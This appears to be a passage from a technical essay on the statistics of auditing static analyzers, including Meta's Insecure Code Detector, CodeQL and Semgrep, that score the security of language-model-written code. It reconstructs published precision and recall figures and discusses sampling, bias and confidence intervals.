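Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many reviews. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents a statistics tool that reports nothing for fewer than 15 items. Fifteen is a low bar, though, because the interval for an analyzer's precision can still run from 55% to 93%, and analyzers at those two values are very different tools.

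The right-hand column matters most for recall. If the reviewers had found no insecure code among their 50 passed completions, the estimated recall would be 100%. But the sample would also be compatible with a false omission rate of about 7%, or about 57 missed completions among the 800 that passed. With 160 insecure completions among the flagged ones, recall could be as low as 160 ÷ 217 = 74%.

Lawyers face a similar problem when they search millions of documents for evidence and need to know how much they missed. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) describes a search that retrieves 2,000 documents, half of them relevant, and leaves behind 100,000, of which 3,000 are relevant. Its true recall is 25%. If reviewers read 100 documents from each group, every relevant one they find among the unretrieved stands for 1,000. Assuming they also find 50 relevant documents among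 the retrieved, finding three among the unretrieved gives the correct 25%, finding one gives 50%, and finding none, which happens about 5% of the time, gives 100%. The average estimate is 31%, so the method is biased upwards even with correct weights. Webber also notes that people who evaluate their own search have a perverse incentive, because they can improve their expected score by reading fewer of the documents it left behind. The maker of an analyzer has the same incentive when auditing it.

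For the audit with 50 reviews in each group, Arifin and Yusof's tutorial has a formula for the margin of error on recall:

margin = 1.96 × recall × (1 − recall) × √(a + b + c)

- a = 1,000 ÷ (200 × 800) = 0.006, for chance variation in how many completions the analyzer flags
- b = 10 ÷ (40 × 50) = 0.005, for the flagged sample
- c = 40 ÷ (10 × 50) = 0.080, for the passed sample

The margin is 15 percentage points, so recall is between 35% and 65%. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the passed sample. If the reviewers had read 20 flagged and 80 passed completions and found the same shares of insecure code, the recall interval would shrink to 37–63%, but the precision interval would widen from 67–89% to 58–92%. An auditor who mainly wants to estimate recall should therefore spend most of the reviews on passed code, even though most of it will be secure. These recall intervals are rough.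 Webber found that symmetric intervals like these often miss the true value, and recommends simulating the plausible numbers of insecure items in each group.

### Ten completions of one prompt

All these intervals assume that completions are independent. But benchmarks usually request several completions for each prompt, and a model that makes a mistake in one will often repeat it in the others.

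Suppose the 50 flagged completions in the sample come from only five prompts, ten from each. The reviewers uphold every flag for four of the prompts. For the fifth they reject all ten, because the analyzer wrongly flagged the same harmless line each time. Precision is 40 ÷ 50 = 80%, with a Wilson interval of 67–89%. But all ten completions from a prompt got the same verdict, so the reviewers effectively saw five cases, of which the analyzer got four right. The interval for 4 of 5 is 38–96%.

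Completions of one prompt are rarely this uniform, so the truth usually lies between the two intervals. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, uses a correction from survey research, Kish's design effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (m − 1)

Here m is the number of completions per prompt. The correlation ρ is 1 if all completions of a prompt get the same label and 0 if knowing the prompt doesn't help predict the label. Dividing the number of completions by the design effect gives the number of independent completions that would be equally informative.

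Firouzi and Ghafari had 1,080 completions, ten for each of 108 tasks. If ρ, the correlation between labels within a task, were 1/3, the design effect would be 1 + 9/3 = 4, and the 1,080 completions would give only as much precision as 270 independent ones. The reviewers called 39% of the completions insecure, and the margin of error on that share would double from about 3 percentage points to 6. The value of 1/3 is only an illustration, taken from an example in Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) in which questions range evenly from those a model always gets wrong to those it always gets right. In an audit, ρ could well be higher, and anyone with the labels can calculate it. Miller found that allowing for groups of related questions made the standard error three times as large on one reading-comprehension test and only 1.1 times as large on another.

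The remedy is to spread the reviews over as many prompts as possible. With ρ at 1/3, reading ten completions from each of 10 prompts gives a margin twice as wide as reading one from each of 100, though both take 100 reviews. If the sample has to include several completions per prompt, the auditor can calculate the interval by treating each prompt's completions as one unit. The software library *evalci* (2026) does this by repeatedly drawing random sets of prompts, each with all its completions, and recording how much the result varies. This still requires enough prompts. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb that such corrections tend to produce intervals that are too narrow when there are fewer than about 50 groups, which here are prompts. In simulations by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova using small samples of grouped questions, only a Bayesian model that included the groups produced intervals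 that contained the true value as often as they should.

### Weakness classes and languages

An analyzer uses different rules to detect SQL injection in Python and buffer overruns in C, so it may be good at detecting one and useless for the other. A single recall figure for both depends on how many tasks of each kind the benchmark contains. Auditors should therefore stratify the sample, which means grouping the completions by weakness class and language and drawing from each group separately. Meta's audit of the ICD, for example, took 50 completions for each language.

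Stratifying can also make the overall estimate more precise. Suppose 160 of the 800 passed completions belong to a weakness class for which the analyzer has no good rule, and 120 of them are insecure. The other 640 contain only 40 insecure completions. A random sample of 50 would include 10 from the first group on average, but it could include 6 or 14, which would shift the estimated false omission rate. If the auditor fixes the split at 10 and 40, the margin of error falls from 11 percentage points to 8. Getting the same margin without the fixed split would take about 95 reviews. Webber adds that reviewers should read more completions from groups where the share they are estimating is near 50%, because small samples vary most there.

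The estimates for individual classes are still imprecise, however. Ten weakness classes in eight languages, each with flagged and passed completions, make 160 groups, and reading even 15 completions from each would mean 2,400 reviews. Most auditors therefore have to choose a few classes to measure precisely and combine the rest. If they read equal numbers from classes of unequal size, they also have to weight the classes when calculating an overall figure, for the same reason that they weight flagged and passed code.

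### A sample fixed in advance

Auditors can also bias a result by deciding when to stop. If they read flags until the precision looks good, they will report a precision that is too high. To rule this out, researchers can pre-register an audit by publishing the sample size, sampling method and criteria before they have any data.

*Specification Before Generation* (Dhuri, 2026) tested whether placing a 267-word list of requirements before the prompt makes models write safer code. Five models each completed 50 tasks with and without the list. Nine checkers that Dhuri had written scored the 500 outputs and produced 171 findings. Before generating any code, Dhuri had planned to manually audit 10% of the findings, drawn with a random seed so that others could repeat the draw. Dhuri was the only reviewer and upheld all 18 findings in the sample.

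Dhuri upheld all 18 findings, which gives a Wilson interval for precision of 82% to 100%. A lower limit of 95% would have required upholding 73 out of 73. Dhuri therefore doesn't claim a precision figure, only "no false positive found in a 10 percent seeded audit". The findings were also spread unevenly across the checkers. Eight of the 18 came from the checker for amounts of money stored as imprecise floating-point numbers, and three checkers, including the one for SQL injection, contributed none. The person who judged the findings had also written the rules that produced them.

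The manual audit also can't be used to judge the verdicts of Bandit, one of the four common tools, because it included none of the 64 issues of medium or high severity that Bandit reported in the same outputs.

Dhuri sampled only findings, so the audit could not reveal problems in the outputs without findings. About two weeks after generating the code, Dhuri discovered that 16 outputs broke off mid-statement. The checkers that parse code couldn't read these files and reported nothing, so nearly all of them had counted as clean. Fourteen of the 16 came from prompts with the list of requirements, which made the list look slightly better than it was. The study's conclusions held when Dhuri excluded the affected tasks, but a reviewer reading a few dozen of the outputs without findings would have had a good chance of noticing the broken files earlier.

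## Audit results for Meta's Insecure Code Detector

The first CyberSecEval paper devotes one paragraph to the audit that found the ICD had 96% precision and 79% recall. For each programming language, Bhatt and colleagues labelled 50 completions of their own test prompts by hand as secure or insecure, then compared the labels with the ICD's verdicts. The ICD covers eight languages, so they presumably labelled 400 completions. The paper shows the results for individual languages only in a chart.

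### Gaps in the published account

Bhatt and colleagues don't say who labelled the completions, whether the reviewers had seen the ICD's verdicts, or whether anyone labelled a completion twice. They therefore give no measure of agreement, and anchoring on those verdicts could have raised both figures. They also don't say how they chose the 50 completions, which of the seven models wrote them, or how many were insecure.

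Meta's researchers have described other checks more fully. In the same paper, they tested a language model that judges whether answers would help an attacker, and say they inspected 465 randomly sampled responses. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) had four people rate phishing dialogues "blindly", which may mean that the raters knew neither which model had written each dialogue nor what score the automatic judge had given it.

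The paper also gives no criterion for "insecure". The reviewers probably looked for insecure practices, since the ICD does. Meta's CodeShield filter uses the ICD to block insecure code as a model writes it. According to CodeShield's PyPI page, the tool also flags practices that aren't directly exploitable.

Results by weakness class are also missing, but 400 completions could not have supported many of them. An even spread over 50 CWEs would give only eight completions per class, and the real spread is far from even. *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (Datta, Aljohani and Do, 2025) reports that a corrected version of the benchmark has 1,404 prompts, of which 152 test for weak random-number generators (CWE-338) and only one tests for missing authentication (CWE-306). If the audited sample had a similar mix, it included about 43 completions for CWE-338 and probably none for CWE-306.

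### A possible reconstruction of the four cells

Wan and colleagues also write that CodeShield identifies about 190 patterns "with an accuracy of 90%", but they don't explain the 90% figure. If it is the share of correct verdicts in the same audit, it is enough to calculate the missing counts.

Let s be the share of completions that the reviewers called insecure. The ICD missed 21% of these, or 0.21s. It correctly flagged 0.79s, and because 4 in every 100 flags were wrong, its false positives were 0.79s × 4 ÷ 96 = 0.033s. The two kinds of error must add up to 10% of all completions:

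0.21s + 0.033s = 0.10, so s = 41%

For 400 completions, that gives roughly this table:

| | Reviewers: insecure | Reviewers: secure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ICD: flagged** | 130 | 5 | 135 |
| **ICD: passed** | 35 | 230 | 265 |
| **Total** | 165 | 235 | 400 |

The counts reproduce all three published figures, but the counts depend on a loosely worded claim about accuracy. The insecure share would be 49% if the true accuracy were 88%, and 33% if it were 92%.

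With these counts, the Wilson interval is 92–98% for precision and 72–84% for recall, so the overall figures would be fairly precise estimates for this benchmark. The figures for individual languages would be imprecise because each language would have only about 20 insecure completions. If the ICD caught 16 of those 20, the interval for its recall would be 58–92%.

The reconstructed table suggests that the team drew the sample more or less at random, since the ICD flagged 34% of it, close to the 30% of completions it flags in the benchmark. If the team had instead pooled equal numbers of flagged and passed completions, a reported recall of 79% would fall to about 62% after weighting to match the benchmark's 30% rate.

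### Prompts built from the tool's own findings

Even a perfectly random sample of these completions would favour the ICD, because Meta used the ICD to build the prompts.

One of the paper's examples is a call in a C program to `strcpy`, which copies text without checking whether it fits in the destination. An ICD rule matches the call, so the ten lines before it become an autocomplete prompt. Those lines might create a buffer and read a file name, and the obvious next step is to copy the name into the buffer. A model that repeats the original programmer's mistake will probably write `strcpy` too, and the rule that selected the prompt will flag it.

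Meta never builds a prompt around a flaw that no ICD rule describes, such as a function that deletes a customer's record without checking who made the request. A model may still write such a flaw in response to another prompt, but it will do so less often than on tasks chosen without the ICD. The insecure completions that reviewers see therefore contain a larger share of patterns that the rules cover, which raises the measured recall.

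The size of the effect depends on how much the mix changes. Suppose the ICD catches 95% of insecure completions that contain a pattern it knows and 5% of the rest. If known patterns make up 82% of the insecure completions, recall is 0.82 × 95% + 0.18 × 5% = 79%, as in the audit. On other tasks, where known patterns might make up only 40%, the same rules would have 41% recall. These shares are invented, and Meta has not published the data needed to estimate the real ones. An auditor could estimate them by labelling completions of prompts from another source.

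*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* provides a parallel, with recall of 80 to 94% on analyzer-selected tasks. It calls even this an optimistic ceiling, and concludes from its three benchmarks together that static analysis detects only a small part of the insecurity in model-written code. Task selection can't explain the whole difference between the benchmarks, because a language model decided which programs were insecure on the selected tasks, while BaxBench, one of the other two, counted a program as insecure if an exploit succeeded.

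The prompts probably inflate precision too, because they are designed to provoke insecure code, and precision rises with the share of code that is insecure. This matters when the 96% is quoted outside the benchmark. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) quotes it for CodeShield, part of a security system that Meta runs in production. If 5% of the code there is insecure and the error rates from the reconstructed table still apply, then in every 1,000 completions the filter would correctly flag about 40 of the 50 insecure ones and wrongly flag about 20 of the 950 secure ones. Its precision would be about two-thirds.

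### The authors' case for the ICD

Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that the ICD, like all static analysis, produces false positives and false negatives. They say its accuracy "isn't perfect" but is sufficient to evaluate a model's overall tendency to write insecure code across hundreds of test cases. Wan and colleagues add that the tests focus on obviously insecure practices and leave out subtle bugs that depend on complex program logic.

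This position is reasonable for rough comparisons. If the ICD makes errors at the same rate on every model's code, a model that writes more insecure code will also receive more flags, so the ranking will be right even though the percentages are wrong. The selection effect is not a problem for these comparisons either, as long as readers interpret the score as covering only the practices in the rule set.

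Small differences between models' scores may reflect differences in the ICD's recall rather than in how often the models write insecure code. On the autocomplete tests, Wan and colleagues report insecure code in 30.55% of completions by Meta's Llama 3 405B and 29.84% of those by GPT-4 Turbo. If a little over a third of each model's completions were really insecure, and the ICD's recall was 79% on Llama's code and 77% on GPT-4 Turbo's, the difference in recall alone would produce this gap of 0.7 percentage points. A sample of 400 completions from an unstated mix of models can't rule out a difference in recall of two points, or even ten.

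One of the benchmark's best-known findings is that better coding models write more insecure code. This finding is already shaky, and it would be weaker still if the comparison with code quality were its only support. The quality score is higher when a completion more closely resembles the original code, which in every test contains a practice that the ICD flags. A completion that copied the original exactly would get the highest quality score and fail the security test, so the method itself produces some of the correlation.

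The authors' explanation is that better models learn more insecure habits from their training data. Wan and colleagues saw the same trend with model size, which doesn't depend on the quality score. But larger models may also be better at reproducing the original code, especially if they saw it in training. Bhatt and colleagues list such contamination as a limitation.

### Later versions and an outside critique

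Meta reported the same two figures, 96% and 79%, in papers from 2023, 2024 and 2025. They seem to come from one audit, though a reader could easily count three. *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) kept the insecure-code tests unchanged and referred readers to the first paper. Three months later, Wan and colleagues described the 50 completions per language in almost the same words as the 2023 paper and gave the same figures. Chennabasappa and colleagues then credited the labelling to Wan and colleagues.

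Meta (2025) announced one addition for CyberSecEval 4, AutoPatchBench, which tests whether AI systems can repair 136 known vulnerabilities in C and C++ code.

The tool may have changed since the audit. Bhatt and colleagues counted 189 rules in 2023, and Wan and colleagues counted about 190 patterns in 2024, so the rule set probably stayed much the same between those papers. The 2023 version used weggli rules for C and C++, but Meta's *CodeShield* documentation mentions only Semgrep rules and regular expressions. If Meta replaced the weggli rules, the audit results no longer apply to those two languages. The package listing in piwheels' *codeshield* shows releases on 18 and 19 April 2024 and none after that, but Meta can also edit the rules in its public repository without a new release.

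In the main outside critique, *Rethinking CyberSecEval* (2024), Hariharan and colleagues found, according to Datta and colleagues, that some prompts could only be answered with insecure code and that others gave hints through comments and the names of variables or functions. Removing the first problem raised the share of secure completions by 10.4 percentage points, and removing the second raised it by 17.7. The corrected benchmark, *Instruct Prime*, has 1,404 prompts.

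An audit of verdicts can't detect this problem. If a prompt requires `strcpy` and the model uses it, the ICD flags the code, the reviewer agrees, and the completion counts as a true positive. The verdict is right, but it reveals little about what the model would have written without that requirement. Such prompts may also have raised the ICD's recall, because they elicit the patterns its rules describe. The 79% recall therefore shouldn't be applied to *Instruct Prime* without new labels.

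### The ICD as the only judge

Researchers continue to use the ICD. The UK AI Security Institute's *CyberSecEval 4*, an adaptation of Meta's suite, includes insecure-code detection, and QCRI's *CyberSecEval 3* test scores models with CodeShield. *LLM-CSEC* (2025) used CodeShield, CodeQL and Snyk Code on C and C++ code, so CodeShield's results could be compared with those of the other two tools.

Datta and colleagues relied on the ICD alone to detect insecure code. They gave five open models the prompts from *Instruct Prime*, and on average 70.7% of the first answers counted as secure. They then showed each model its earlier attempts and the ICD's findings and asked for a revision. After three rounds, the average was 79.4%.

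They acknowledge that the ICD can miss context and raise false alarms, but they report no manual check of its verdicts. They manually reviewed a different step, in which GPT-4o sorted the answers into complete code, incomplete code, plain text and mixtures. They counted everything except complete code as insecure, whatever the ICD found. This prevents a model from scoring well by writing prose, but it also means that an "insecure" answer may contain no security flaw and that Meta's 96% doesn't apply to the combined verdict.

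The revisions create a further problem because the ICD both provides the feedback and evaluates the result. In the reconstructed audit, the ICD flagged 130 of 165 insecure completions. Suppose the models revise 40 of those 130 until the flag disappears, which is close to the proportional drop that Datta and colleagues found. If all 40 repairs are genuine, 125 insecure completions remain and the ICD flags 90, so recall falls from 79% to 72%. If half of the revisions only rewrite the flaw in a form the rules don't match, 145 insecure completions remain, recall falls to 62%, and the drop in flagged completions is twice the real drop in insecure ones.

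Datta and colleagues report that, averaged over the five models, about 85% of the Python programs counted as secure, against 57% of the C# programs. They suggest that Python is easier for models to handle securely. They may be right, but a weaker set of rules for Python would produce the same pattern. If 43% of the programs in each language were insecure, and the ICD caught all of them in C# but only 35% in Python, the reported rates would be almost exactly these. Such a large difference in detection is unlikely, but a smaller one could still explain part of the gap.

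## Audit results for CodeQL and Semgrep

In published audits of model-written code, CodeQL's precision ranges from 67% to 95%, and its recall is either 34% or 90%. The lowest figures come from the largest audit, by Firouzi and Ghafari. Of the three audits described here, it is the only one whose reviewers labelled every completion, whether flagged or passed, so its recall estimate is free of verification bias.

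### Where the 1,080 completions came from

Firouzi and Ghafari took their completions from the benchmark in *Benchmarking Prompt Engineering Techniques for Secure Code Generation with GPT Models* (2025), for which Bruni, Gabrielli and colleagues asked OpenAI models for ten answers to each of 202 Python tasks. Some of the tasks came from LLMSecEval, in which Tony and colleagues had rewritten Pearce and colleagues' unfinished programs as plain-English requests. The rest came from SecurityEval, a set of 130 unfinished functions covering 75 types of weakness. Both sets label each task with the weakness it is likely to provoke.

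Bruni and colleagues chose these sets because models usually answer them with complete programs, which analyzers handle better than fragments. If an analyzer still reported a syntax error, they extracted the code again or generated a new answer. Broken code therefore can't be the reason for the low recall in the audit.

Firouzi and Ghafari audited code that GPT-4o had revised through recursive criticism and improvement, a technique they chose because Bruni and colleagues had found that it gave the most secure code. The model answers the task, is asked to find security problems in its answer, and then rewrites the code to address them, all without an analyzer. The redirect check that `https://example.com@evil.com` could pass was one of these rewrites. Since the model has already had a chance to remove the flaws it recognises, those that remain are probably subtler than the flaws in a first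 draft. CodeQL and Semgrep might have had higher recall on the first drafts.

Firouzi and Ghafari kept the 108 tasks whose target weakness is on the CWE Top 25, MITRE's list of the most dangerous weaknesses. Their two reviewers, a doctoral student and a master's student, both labelled 108 completions and agreed with a kappa of 0.94. With 39% of the code insecure, that kappa corresponds to about three disagreements.

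The reviewers also read GPT-4o's critiques, and found that 64% of the code was secure when the critique was specific to the program and 56% when it gave general advice. Reading a critique before labelling the code could have biased their labels toward the model's opinion. Firouzi and Ghafari don't say whether the reviewers read the critiques first, or whether they knew the analyzers' verdicts.

### The rebuilt outcome tables

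The published results are percentages, but the counts can be calculated from them to within a few completions. The reviewers called 39% of the 1,080 completions insecure, which is 421. CodeQL flagged 20%, or 216. Its recall of 0.34 implies 143 true positives and its precision of 0.67 implies 145, so 144 is a fair estimate. The other three cells of the confusion matrix follow by subtraction. Semgrep flagged 40%, or 432, and its recall of 0.54 and precision of 0.52 imply about 226 true positives.

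| | Reviewers: insecure | Reviewers: secure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CodeQL: flagged** | 144 | 72 | 216 |
| **CodeQL: passed** | 277 | 587 | 864 |
| **Semgrep: flagged** | 226 | 206 | 432 |
| **Semgrep: passed** | 195 | 453 | 648 |

Semgrep wrongly flagged 206 completions and missed 195 insecure ones. Because these errors nearly cancelled out, using Semgrep alone would have given an insecure-code rate of 40%, compared with the reviewers' 39%. CodeQL wrongly flagged 72 completions and missed 277 insecure ones, so its rate was 20%, about half the reviewers' figure.

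Semgrep's reported rate would not match the true rate for a model that wrote insecure code much less often. If only 10% of a model's completions were insecure, and Semgrep's recall and specificity stayed the same, the reported rate would fall only from 40% to 34%, although the true rate would fall by nearly three quarters.

A pass from either tool is also weak evidence that code is secure. Overall, 39% of these completions were insecure, compared with 32% (277 of 864) of those that CodeQL passed and 30% of those that Semgrep passed.

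CodeQL raised far fewer false alarms than Semgrep, with a specificity of 89% against 69%, but Semgrep found more of the flaws. Firouzi and Ghafari combine precision and recall into the F-measure, an average that falls closer to the lower of the two, and report 0.53 for Semgrep and 0.45 for CodeQL. The F-measure ignores true negatives, where CodeQL has most of its advantage.

If the ten completions per task gave a design effect of 4, the margin of error on either tool's recall would be about 9 percentage points. The 20-point gap in recall would still be too large to attribute to chance, but the 15-point gap in precision would be borderline.

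### The agreement figures don't fit the tables

Firouzi and Ghafari say that 61% of CodeQL's reports and 65% of Semgrep's matched the reviewers' labels. The rebuilt tables give different numbers:

- CodeQL: (144 + 587) ÷ 1,080 = 68%
- Semgrep: (226 + 453) ÷ 1,080 = 63%

Rounding can't explain why the stated agreement rates, 61% for CodeQL and 65% for Semgrep, differ from those calculated from the tables. Even if every published percentage is off by as much as rounding allows, the tables give CodeQL an agreement rate of at least 66% and Semgrep a rate of at most 64%. To agree with the reviewers on only 61% of completions while flagging 20% of them, CodeQL would need about 108 true positives, which would make its precision 50% instead of the published 67%. The stated rates also can't be shares of flagged completions only, because those shares are the precision figures. The discrepancy remains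 unexplained and reverses the ranking, since Semgrep agrees with the reviewers more often than CodeQL according to the stated rates but less often according to the tables.

Neither CodeQL nor Semgrep agreed closely with the reviewers. The reviewers judged 61% of the completions secure, so a tool that called every completion secure would agree with them 61% of the time. Kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. Calculated from the tables, it is 0.26 between CodeQL and the reviewers, 0.22 between Semgrep and the reviewers, and 0.94 between the two reviewers.

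### Findings about other weaknesses

Although the reviewers labelled only the target weakness, the numbers suggest that the audit also counted the analyzers' findings about other weaknesses.

Bruni and colleagues did filter out such findings in their main measure, which counted a completion as vulnerable only if both analyzers reported the suspected weakness or one that MITRE lists as closely related. By this measure, about 53 of GPT-4o's 2,020 completions (2.62%) were vulnerable after one round of self-criticism. Even if all 53 belonged to the 108 audited tasks, they would make up only 5% of the audited code. In the audit, flags shared by both tools had a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.30, which implies that both tools flagged about 166 completions, or 15% of the audited code.

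Firouzi and Ghafari most likely counted a completion as flagged if an analyzer reported anything at all. They might instead have matched findings to weaknesses more loosely, or run different versions of the tools. Bruni and colleagues counted an average of 0.40 unfiltered findings per completion, or about 800 in total, which is enough to produce that many flags.

If this explanation is right, the measured precision is too low, because some of the false positives are correct warnings about other flaws, and the measured recall is too high, because some of the true positives match the reviewers' verdict only by coincidence. The error in recall could be large, since with the filter in place the two tools could have agreed on at most 53 of the 421 insecure completions, a joint recall of 13% instead of 30%.

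The audit also shows that a strict measure can miss most of the insecure code. Even if none of the completions for the 94 tasks outside the audit were insecure, the 421 that the reviewers judged insecure would still be 21% of all 2,020, eight times the 2.62% that the benchmark reports.

Bruni and colleagues warn against taking their figure as an absolute rate but defend it as a way to compare prompting techniques. They cite the earlier SecurityEval paper, in which two analyzers found far fewer flaws than a manual search of code from two models, but the difference between the models stayed in proportion. It is doubtful that this holds for self-criticism. By the benchmark's measure, one round of self-criticism removed 65% of the vulnerable GPT-4o completions. If the model mostly repairs the textbook flaws that analyzers recognise, the real improvement is smaller. The audit can't settle this,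 because the reviewers read only revised code.

### Combining the two tools

Researchers who distrust a single analyzer often run two. They can flag a completion only if both tools do, as Bruni and colleagues did, or if at least one does, as Gong and colleagues did with CodeQL, Bandit and a human reviewer. The audit's figures for shared flags allow an estimate of what each rule achieves.

| Flagged by | Completions | Reviewers: insecure | Share insecure |
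|---|---|---|---|
| **Both tools** | 166 | 126 | 76% |
| **Semgrep only** | 266 | 100 | 38% |
| **CodeQL only** | 50 | 18 | 36% |
| **Neither** | 598 | 177 | 30% |

A flag from both tools roughly doubled the chance that a completion was insecure, from 39% to 76%. A flag from one tool alone told the reader almost nothing, because about 37% of those completions were insecure, slightly below the average for the whole set. (The share for CodeQL alone is rough, since rounding in the published figures could put it anywhere from about a quarter to a half.)

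Requiring both tools to flag a completion therefore gives the best precision but misses 70% of the insecure code, and the reported rate would be 15%. Accepting a flag from either tool raises recall to 244 ÷ 421 = 58% and lowers precision to 244 ÷ 482 = 51%. This finds 18 more insecure completions than Semgrep alone but adds 32 false alarms.

The second tool adds so little recall because the two tools mostly find the same flaws. Of the 144 insecure completions that CodeQL flagged, Semgrep also flagged 126. If their detections were unrelated, both tools would have flagged about 18% of the insecure completions and both would have missed about 30%. In fact, both flagged 30% and both missed 42%. Some flaws seem to be easy for any analyzer to detect, and neither tool has a rule for others. Similar results from two analyzers are therefore weaker support for a benchmark's findings than they may seem,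 because both can miss the same code.

### Warnings in generated web applications

Two other audits found much higher precision. In *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities*, Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026) studied whether an attacker who sees only an application's features, such as a login page or a file upload, can predict the flaws in its hidden code. They used CodeQL and Semgrep to label web applications written by six models, including Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5.2. They treated the analyzers' findings as the correct answers, so they needed to know how many were real.

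A human expert reviewed the findings in a random subset of the applications and upheld 82% of CodeQL's and 74% of Semgrep's. Kordonsky and colleagues don't state how many applications or findings the expert read, so confidence intervals can't be calculated. If the expert had read 50 findings from each tool and upheld 41 of CodeQL's and 37 of Semgrep's, the intervals would be 69–90% and 60–84%. The expert would have needed about 200 independent findings from each tool to show that the 8-point difference wasn't due to chance.

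Findings from the same application are not independent, and a few rules may dominate the sample. Missing rate limits, which CodeQL's JavaScript rule reports when a visitor can call a request handler as often as they like, are among the recurring flaws for five of the six models. An expert can check such a finding quickly by looking for a limiter in the code. If the sample contained many of these findings, the 82% reflects CodeQL's performance on one easily checked rule more than its overall performance.

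Kordonsky and colleagues argue that the precision figures make their results conservative, because they compare models with each other and don't count total flaws. This is unconvincing because false positives inflate the number of flaws. Missed flaws would be a reason to call a count conservative, but the expert didn't look for them. Kordonsky and colleagues also argue that recurring patterns must come from the models, since both scanners found them. But if a model reuses a harmless template in many applications and an analyzer wrongly flags it each time, the false positive will recur as reliably as a real flaw would. A second scanner is only a partial defence, because two scanners can make the same mistakes. In Firouzi and Ghafari's audit, both tools wrongly flagged the same 40 or so secure completions, when about 23 would be expected if their errors were unrelated.

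### Forty completions and a corrected rule set

The highest figures for CodeQL come from *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Model editing changes a small part of a model's parameters to alter a specific behaviour. Sun and colleagues used it to make small open models write safer code, and measured success by the share of completions that CodeQL passed. They checked CodeQL by inspecting 40 completions by hand.

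They balanced the sample between flagged and passed completions but don't say how they chose within each half. CodeQL agreed with them on 37 of the 40. There was one false positive and there were two false negatives, and the three percentages they report (95.0% precision, 90.5% recall and 92.5% accuracy) fit this table:

| | Manual inspection: insecure | Manual inspection: secure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
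| **CodeQL: flagged** | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| **CodeQL: passed** | 2 | 18 | 20 |

The precision estimate is sound if the 20 flagged completions were a random draw, though its interval is wide, at 76% to 99%. The recall figure was calculated by pooling the flagged and passed halves of the sample without weighting them, so it holds only if CodeQL flags half of all completions. After editing, it usually flagged fewer. With the paper's own method at the lowest temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is), CodeQL passed about 71% of completions from Llama 3.1 8B and about 85% from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Weighting by those rates gives a recall of 80% for Llama and 63% for Qwen.

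Even these figures depend on two missed flaws among 20 passed completions. The interval for that 10% false omission rate is 3–30%, so recall for the Llama model could be between 57% and 93%.

Sun and colleagues give two simplified examples, both in C, of where they disagreed with CodeQL. In the false positive, CodeQL warned of an overflow in a program that writes a random number between 0 and 1, with two decimals, into a 100-byte buffer, but the text is only four characters long. In one of the false negatives, a program requests memory and uses it without checking whether the request succeeded. CodeQL reported nothing, although the program would crash if the request failed.

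The reviewers seem to have used a different standard for each example. They rejected the overflow warning because the overflow can't happen in this program, which is the test for an exploitable vulnerability. They counted the missing check as a flaw without showing that an attacker could make the memory request fail, which is closer to the test for an insecure practice. Applying the first test to both examples might have turned the false negative into a true negative, and applying the second might have made the overflow warning correct. With 40 completions, each decision like this changes precision or recall by about 5 percentage points.

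Their CodeQL setup also differed from a general scan. They used 41 rules: 29 official CodeQL queries and 12 written for particular scenarios in earlier benchmarks. Researchers on one of those benchmarks had already inspected the queries by hand and reported one false positive and one false negative to the CodeQL team. Sun and colleagues used the version with both errors fixed. Fixing the rules is good practice for a benchmark, but people had corrected them on the same kind of tasks that the 40 completions came from, so the 95% precision shouldn't be applied to CodeQL's standard rules on unfamiliar tasks.

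### Why the figures differ

| | Firouzi and Ghafari | Kordonsky and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Code** | Python programs that GPT-4o had revised | Web applications by six models | Short Python and C/C++ completions by small open models |
| **Reviewed** | 1,080 completions | Findings in a random subset of applications, number not stated | 40 completions, half of them flagged |
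| **CodeQL precision** | 67% | 82% | 95% |
| **CodeQL recall** | 34% | Not measured | 90%, or roughly 63–80% after weighting |
| **Semgrep precision** | 52% | 74% | Not tested |

Precision rises with the share of insecure code, but this can explain only a small part of the gap. If 50% of the completions in Firouzi and Ghafari's audit had been insecure instead of 39%, CodeQL's precision at the same recall and specificity would have been 76%, still well below 95%.

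The labelling question could explain much more. Kordonsky and colleagues asked their expert whether each finding was right about the weakness it reported, so a correct warning about any weakness counted as correct. In Firouzi and Ghafari's audit, the same warning counted as a false positive unless the completion also had the target weakness. If 45% of each tool's false positives in that audit were correct warnings about other weaknesses, counting them as correct would raise CodeQL's precision to (144 + 32) ÷ 216 = 81% and Semgrep's to (226 + 93) ÷ 432 = 74%, almost the same as the expert's figures. The 45% is chosen to produce this match, and one audit counts completions while the other counts findings, so the calculation cannot establish the real share. It does show that the two audits' results for the tools may not conflict at all.

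The choice of tasks probably affects recall the most. Sun and colleagues studied 26 weakness classes for which CodeQL has a suitable rule or someone had written one. These include none of the four classes that Pearce and colleagues marked entirely by hand, such as missing authentication and unrestricted file upload. Firouzi and Ghafari selected their tasks from the Top 25 without considering whether an analyzer could detect the weakness. A tool has zero recall on any class for which it has no rule. If half of the 421 insecure completions belonged to classes without a CodeQL rule, CodeQL's recall on the other half would be about 68%, within the weighted range for the tuned rule set.

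The code also differed. Sun and colleagues limited completions to 256 tokens (word fragments) and used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which presumably make more obvious mistakes than GPT-4o does after criticising its own work. The web applications included request handlers and database calls, so CodeQL could find complete data-flow paths, which short programs often lack.

In both audits that covered the two tools, CodeQL's warnings were right more often than Semgrep's. Only Firouzi and Ghafari measured the effect of Semgrep's extra warnings, which caught 82 more insecure completions but added 134 false alarms. Estimating more closely how many of those 134 were really false would not require new reviews, because Bruni and colleagues have published the analyzers' detailed output. Anyone who also has the reviewers' labels could discard the findings about other weaknesses and recalculate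 precision and recall.

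## Audit results for Bandit

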